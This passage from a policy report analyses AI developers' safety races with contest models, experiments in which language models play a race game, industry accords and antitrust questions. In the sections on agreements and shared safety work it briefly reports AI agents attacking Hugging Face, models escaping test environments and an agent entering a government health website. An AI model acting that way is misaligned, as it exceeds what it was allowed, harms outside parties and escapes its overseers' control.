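The payoffs help to explain why so many people took risks even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 7 points, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win by choosing Unsafe just once, which raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points and carries a risk of only 10 percent.

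The evidence is mixed on whether falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, as the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this estimate is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates instead link being ahead to more Unsafe choices.

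The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also keep to a safe pace only while their rivals do, so this result gives some support for the kind of behaviour the model assumes. The researchers hadn't preplanned either analysis, and the estimates show associations without establishing causation.

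In this game, a careless player could lose its own earnings but couldn't destroy its rival's, so there was no shared safety for anyone to free-ride on. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason for having a coordinator.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same two-player game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5 nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

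Published results for five of the models cover each level of risk, based on 20 players per level. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | Unsafe, 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
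| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to risk more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded even more, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People also differed much more from one another than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while the Claude Opus 5 players all fell into one of two. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human average in how often it took risks, but about half of its players fitted none of the patterns.

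Describing a company's executive in the prompt as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Anyone who simulates a race this way could therefore make the industry appear reckless or careful by changing one sentence of the prompt.

The models also may not fully understand the game. In a separate test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but it could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 percent. Qwen wasn't one of the seven models, so they may not share its failures.

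In the few trials with more than two players, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these trials can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

### Leaders and shared funds

Existing experiments on central authority don't include a race. In Hamman, Weber and Woon, *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected a leader to decide how much each member contributed to a public good. Groups mostly chose leaders who made everyone contribute in full, and voted out those who didn't. In some groups, though, a bare majority exploited the others' contributions.

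Full contribution was the best outcome for those groups because no contest followed, but it might not be in Bayer's game. Suppose an elected leader made both players invest all 20 points, and they then fought as hard as Bayer's participants did. With a multiplier of 3, each would finish with about 36 points, compared with the 30 they earned when they chose for themselves. With a multiplier of 1.6, each would finish with about 17, which is less than they earned on their own and less than the 20 they would have kept by investing nothing. At this lower multiplier, a leader who had learned from ordinary public goods games that investing more is always better would hurt the group. An experiment that added an elected leader to Bayer's game could show whether leaders, or the people who vote for them, recognize this in time to avoid the loss.

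It may also matter whether the group sets up its fund before or after the contest. In *To Tender or Not to Tender?*, Heine and Sefton (2018) had 186 people in Nottingham play in teams of three. In some sessions, pairs of teams competed and then each team chose how much to contribute to a public good of its own. In others, a computer deducted the same costs without a contest. Losing teams contributed less than winning teams, which is partly to be expected, since each contribution earned them only half as much. But the gap was wider after a real contest, which suggests that contestants who have already lost a race may be harder to recruit into a common fund than those who have yet to run it.

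## What the models do and do not establish about AI developers

In the models, a central body sets one safety budget for all the contestants. By early December 2026, the leading AI developers had agreed on some shared tests and standards, and several of their leaders had called for slower development. None of the agreements gave a central body control over how much each company spends on safety.

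### What developers have agreed to

The nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how the fund supports independent research and how members voluntarily exchange safety information. The fund adds to the developers' own safety spending but does not set the total. Members could respond by spending less of their own money, as the fixed-budget firms did when an outside fund paid for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran a pilot exercise in 2025 to evaluate the alignment of each other's models (whether they act as their developers intend).

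In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of AI agents in an OpenAI test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

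The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

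On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each developer promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Its text makes each company responsible for its own technology and gives none of them power over another (quoted at length in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump, however, told reporters that the companies would be "policing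 each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but its founders have not said how it would enforce the standards. 李 (2026) adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round of assessments will probably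 leave out Meta and many developers of open models. In the static models, the firm that stays outside a partial agreement gains the most from it.

Ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promise to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

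### Joint spending, standards and slowdowns

These arrangements would affect a race in different ways.

| Agreement | Example among AI developers | What the models imply |
|---|---|---|
| Joint spending on safety | The AI Safety Fund, on a small scale | Ends free-riding if one body sets the total, but developers may spend the gain on racing |
| Common standards | The planned Standards Authority, the Paris call | Depends on whether the standards limit how developers compete |
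| Agreement to slow down | Amodei's proposed limits on progress | Largest gain for developers, with a strong temptation to cheat |

A testing standard can affect the race in almost the same way as joint spending. Suppose every developer must test its system for three months before release. The rule delays the winner but doesn't change who wins. If developers discount the future at 5 percent a year, the delay reduces the prize's value by about 1 percent. If testing also raises the survival probability from 60 to 80 percent, the effective prize in the baseline example rises from 60 to 79. With r = 1, total race effort then rises from 45 to 59.

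Other standards would restrict the race itself. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, notes that Amodei's limits could cover the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers use both to compete. Such limits resemble the restrictions in Polborn's model, where a common rule stops players from gaining an advantage by being reckless. The accord's monitoring and audits are closer to the testing rule, since a developer can comply with them without competing any less hard.

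### One winner, and what the losers lose

The models usually give the whole prize to one winner, but AI developers currently share a market. Customers can pay for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or SpaceXAI's Grok. The models also cover a divided market if effort raises a developer's share in the same way that it would raise the developer's chance of winning the whole prize.

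A developer has less reason to race if it can keep some of its income after falling behind, because that income works like the shared fraction of a prize. Applying this to AI requires knowing how much revenue a developer loses when its models fall a few months behind. Alberto argues that OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field and that the others will struggle to catch up. Even if that is right, it does not show how much the others would still earn.

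The models also assume that developers never recover the effort they put into the race, whereas a losing developer could use its chips for other work. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool". But it also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment that doesn't suit them.

Being able to reuse chips may not leave developers any better off. Suppose the effective prize is 80, and each of four developers can recover half of its race effort whether it wins or loses. Each unit of effort then has a net cost of 0.5, so in a logit contest with r = 1 the developers put in a total of 120 instead of 60. They still lose 60 between them, and their incentives to pay for safety don't change. This assumes they can all obtain the extra chips.

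### Using a rival's safety work

The baseline example assumes that a unit of safety spending does the same good whichever contestant makes it. Recent incidents suggest that developers share some problems. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. Amodei urges every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If the same weakness caused several of these incidents, one company's solution could help the others.

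What a common fund can achieve depends on how much one developer's safety research helps the others. Suppose four developers each have their own risk of causing a disaster, and one of them develops a safety method. If the method works equally well at all four, publishing it does as much good as four separate pieces of research. If it is half as effective at the other three, publishing it does as much good as 2.5 pieces. If it works only at the company that developed it, a central fund would have to pay for similar work at all four. Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum could provide evidence on how well methods transfer, but Felstead found few public details of how it operates.

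Even a safety method that works everywhere helps only if developers adopt it. If one developer ignores the findings of a research fund, the fund can't protect the others from it, so the coordinator may also need to set standards.

### Where the computing power for safety comes from

In the short run, AI developers look more like the firms with fixed budgets than like the baseline firms, which can always buy more safety without slowing down. According to Anthropic's filing, demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. When computing power is short, a developer that needs more of it for safety research must take it from customers or from capability research.

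Developers who take computing power for safety work from customers give them less service now. If they take it from capability research instead, better models arrive later, and so does the point when developers no longer need that research and can use its computing power for customers. Gan compares the two sources by how much each reduces the danger for the same loss to customers.

In Gan's main scenario, customers receive 45 percent of the computing power during the race. If they would receive more than 63.5 percent afterwards, they lose a lot from delay, and the extra computing power for safety research should come from their share. Below that figure, it should come from capability research.

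The answer also depends on how much computing power capability research already uses. In Gan's model, the speed of research grows with the square root of its computing power. Taking one percentage point of the total from research slows progress by about 1 percent when research uses 50 percent, but by only 0.7 percent when it uses 73 percent. Once research uses more than 64 percent, taking computing power from it does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the computing power that research would later free.

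According to one leading lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that taking safety spending from the lab's capability research would therefore hurt customers less. If the share was exactly 73 percent, this conclusion holds only if safety research and other internal uses made up less than about 9 of those 73 percentage points. Capability research may also be the source that most needs coordination, because a developer that cuts it when its rivals do not falls behind them.

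Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge covered a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company's computing power grew. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the pledged amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total after two years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure measures what developers now spend on safety, and the 5 percent share in Gan's scenario is an assumption.

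A coordinator would also have to decide when to spend the money. Gan finds that safety research should receive more computing power relative to customers early in the race than later, because what researchers learn early reduces every later danger. A levy that grows only as fast as the industry would miss some of this benefit.

Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is much harder to distinguish from capability research. A coordinator might therefore find it easier to check how much computing power goes to training than how much goes to safety. Even that check would miss research done by running existing models.

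Safety work can also delay products directly. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on the next model, Astra, after the July incident. TLT (2026) reports that the company pulled a new model in September because of alignment failures. But Gan notes that genuine safety research can also advance capabilities. A central budget that funded such research would speed up the race by improving the technology, in addition to any effect of a more valuable prize.

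### Who pays when something goes wrong

A disaster in the baseline example destroys the prize for everyone. The incidents of 2026 were much smaller. Amodei writes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a disaster could cost people outside the industry a great deal without destroying the market for AI, and a model with only two outcomes leaves out this possibility.

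How much of the harm developers would bear is unsettled. At Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, which assign developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, but the principles are not a plan for future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

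Australia plans to go further, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In November, the Australian government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The same day, it announced mandatory safety rules for every frontier developer operating in the country, with significant penalties for breaking them. It has not yet decided the details.

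If an incident at one company leads to costly rules for all of them, every developer suffers a loss, wherever it stands in the race. This loss is the disaster cost d in the models, and it gives even equal firms in an all-pay contest a reason to pay for safety together. Other penalties apply only to the developer at fault, such as the limits on OpenAI's future models that Florida is seeking in a child safety lawsuit. A developer can reduce its risk of these penalties through its own care, so it has less reason to wait for others to pay.

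### Whether a safer prize means a harder race

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers would race harder if the prize became safer. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 that described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The statement supports the idea of a race but doesn't show how developers would respond to a safer prize. OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face attack is also hard to interpret. The company may have slowed because it expected less from a riskier technology, or because it needed time to fix the problem.

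In experiments with students, effort rose roughly in proportion to the prize, and in Gan's model of competing labs, faster racing offset about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. Neither result is an estimate for actual developers. To obtain one, researchers would need to compare each developer's spending on capability research before and after a change in the expected danger, and separate the effect of that change from the effects of changes in chip supply, competition and the usefulness of AI.

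This response can be reduced to one number. Suppose contestants spend a fraction h of any increase in the effective prize on extra racing. A members' coordinator that sets safety first then buys it until

(1 − h) × p′(S) × V = 1.

In the baseline example, the coordinator buys 9 units of safety if h = 0, 6.1 if h = 1/2, and 4 if h = 3/4, as in the logit contest with r = 1. It buys none if h = 1, as for equal firms in the all-pay contest. A coordinator would learn more about its members' interest in safety from an estimate of h than from a debate over which contest success function best describes AI.

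### Safety that customers pay for

In the baseline example, safety spending only protects the prize, but a safer product can also win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, might give a customer bad legal advice and damage the agency's reputation. Extra safety training by the provider helps all the firms, while each firm's own training helps only that firm.

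Competition generally leads the firms that use the model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose two firms compete in a market of size 1,000, each with a cost of 0.40 per unit, including the expected cost of accidents. The similarity of their products is 0.8, where 1 means identical. Tsoy's formulas give each firm a profit of about 46. If one firm reduces its unit cost to 0.30 through safety training, its profit rises by 29 before it pays for the training, while its rival's falls by 10. The firm would therefore pay up to 29 for training that is worth only 19 to the two firms together.

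When firms compete for customers, a members' coordinator can lower safety instead of raising it. Suppose the four baseline firms set safety before a logit race with r = 1, and each unit a firm spends on safety also brings it sales worth 0.9, all taken from the other three. Firms acting alone now stop adding safety when 6.25/(1 + S)² = 0.1, so they buy 6.9 units in total and survival is 87 percent. A coordinator ignores sales that move from one member to another, so it still buys 4 units, and survival falls to 80 percent. In this example, coordination reduces safety whenever a unit of safety spending takes more than 0.75 in sales from rivals.

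The company that provides the AI model may invest too little in safety for a different reason. In Tsoy's main model, the provider isn't liable for accidents and benefits from safety only through the fees it charges. If extra training adds 10 to its customers' profits but only 5 to its fees, it will not pay more than 5 for the training. Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules increase investment in safety, whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a weak rule could reduce safety. Strict rules also lower profits in Tsoy's model and might drive the provider out of the market.

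Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't easily judge whether a developer has reduced the chance of a rare disaster. Market pressure therefore protects the shared prize only to the extent that the work that prevents everyday errors also prevents disasters. Anthropic has long tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei still supports this but now thinks the industry must also slow down, while Zuckerberg puts more trust in each lab's own incentives.

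### The antitrust question

American antitrust law treats joint spending on safety more favourably than an agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts automatically condemn an agreement between competitors if its only purpose is to limit output. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Developers that agreed to slow down could fall under the stricter rule even if they wanted to make AI safer. Holland & Knight contrasts this with companies that invest in safety research together while each decides its own timetable, an arrangement close to what a members' coordinator does.

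The law is therefore most favorable to the form of coordination that may benefit developers least. In the baseline logit contest, coordinating safety alone gave the firms only about 4 percent of what they could gain by also stopping the race. Because stopping the race is worth so much to them, firms could want an agreement to slow down whether or not it made anyone safer, which is one reason to examine such an agreement carefully.

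Supporters of cooperation point to other industries. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports OpenAI's Chris Lehane's view that airlines may already share sensitive information for safety reasons. The Obama administration also made clear that companies may share information to defend against cyberattacks. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, but Business Today reports that Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together without one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also saw no need to wait for an exemption.

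Felstead argues that the mere possibility of legal action can discourage useful cooperation, and proposes official guidance and safe harbours that would protect specified kinds of joint work. Existing law on research partnerships gives only partial protection. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law.

Critics think an exemption would mainly protect the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of developers asking for both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Cohere has since signed the Paris call, which includes common standards, so Gomez may object less to standards than to letting the largest companies write them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,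 call the request for an exemption a ruse. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules.

Many antitrust specialists take a position between these two. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of several, most of whom opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Tsoy's result adds a reason for concern, because firms that compete on safety could raise their joint profits by agreeing to provide less of it.

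On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case rests on Amodei's essay and the public replies to it that day. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to a joint decision.

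SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move the dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not address whether the companies had broken the law.

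Contest models can't show whether a slowdown would harm customers. In the baseline example, race effort is a pure loss for the firms, and ending it while raising safety to 9 units increases their combined payoff by 67.5. But if each unit of race effort gave customers product improvements worth 1.5, ending all 45 units would make customers lose 67.5, as much as the firms gain, before counting any benefit customers get from greater safety. A court or regulator would need evidence on the value of faster progress, which the models leave out.

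### Which conclusions apply to AI developers

Some results follow from the assumptions alone. For example, contestants free-ride when race effort is fixed, and equal contestants in an all-pay contest gain nothing from safety when they have only the prize at stake. Evidence about AI developers could show that these assumptions don't fit them, but not that the reasoning is wrong.

Other results change direction with quantities that nobody has measured for AI.

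| Question | Answer in the models | What one would need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does more safety spending mean more racing? | Yes if contestants can expand their budgets, no if their resources are fixed | How quickly developers can obtain more chips, staff and money |
| Does a coordinator that can't commit in advance help its members? | In the baseline logit contest, only if r is below 2/3 | How strongly a small lead affects who wins |
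| Does a members' coordinator increase safety? | Not if safety wins enough customers from rivals | How many customers switch to a safer product |
| Would fewer developers be safer? | It depends on what happens to the resources of those that leave | Where their staff and chips would go |
| Does better safety research slow the race? | It can do so by making a safe pace more profitable, but can also encourage faster racing | How the remaining danger changes with speed, and whether developers can punish cheating |

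No contest model can show how likely an AI disaster is. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and also tries 25 percent. When the starting chance is 25 percent, safety research that takes its computing power from customers lowers it to 14 percent. This research cuts the cumulative hazard by about half from either starting point, but the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

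Nobody knows how much a real safety budget would reduce the danger from AI, and the models do not establish it. To find out, researchers would have to study the AI systems themselves, through tests, incident reports and the work of evaluators inside the companies.
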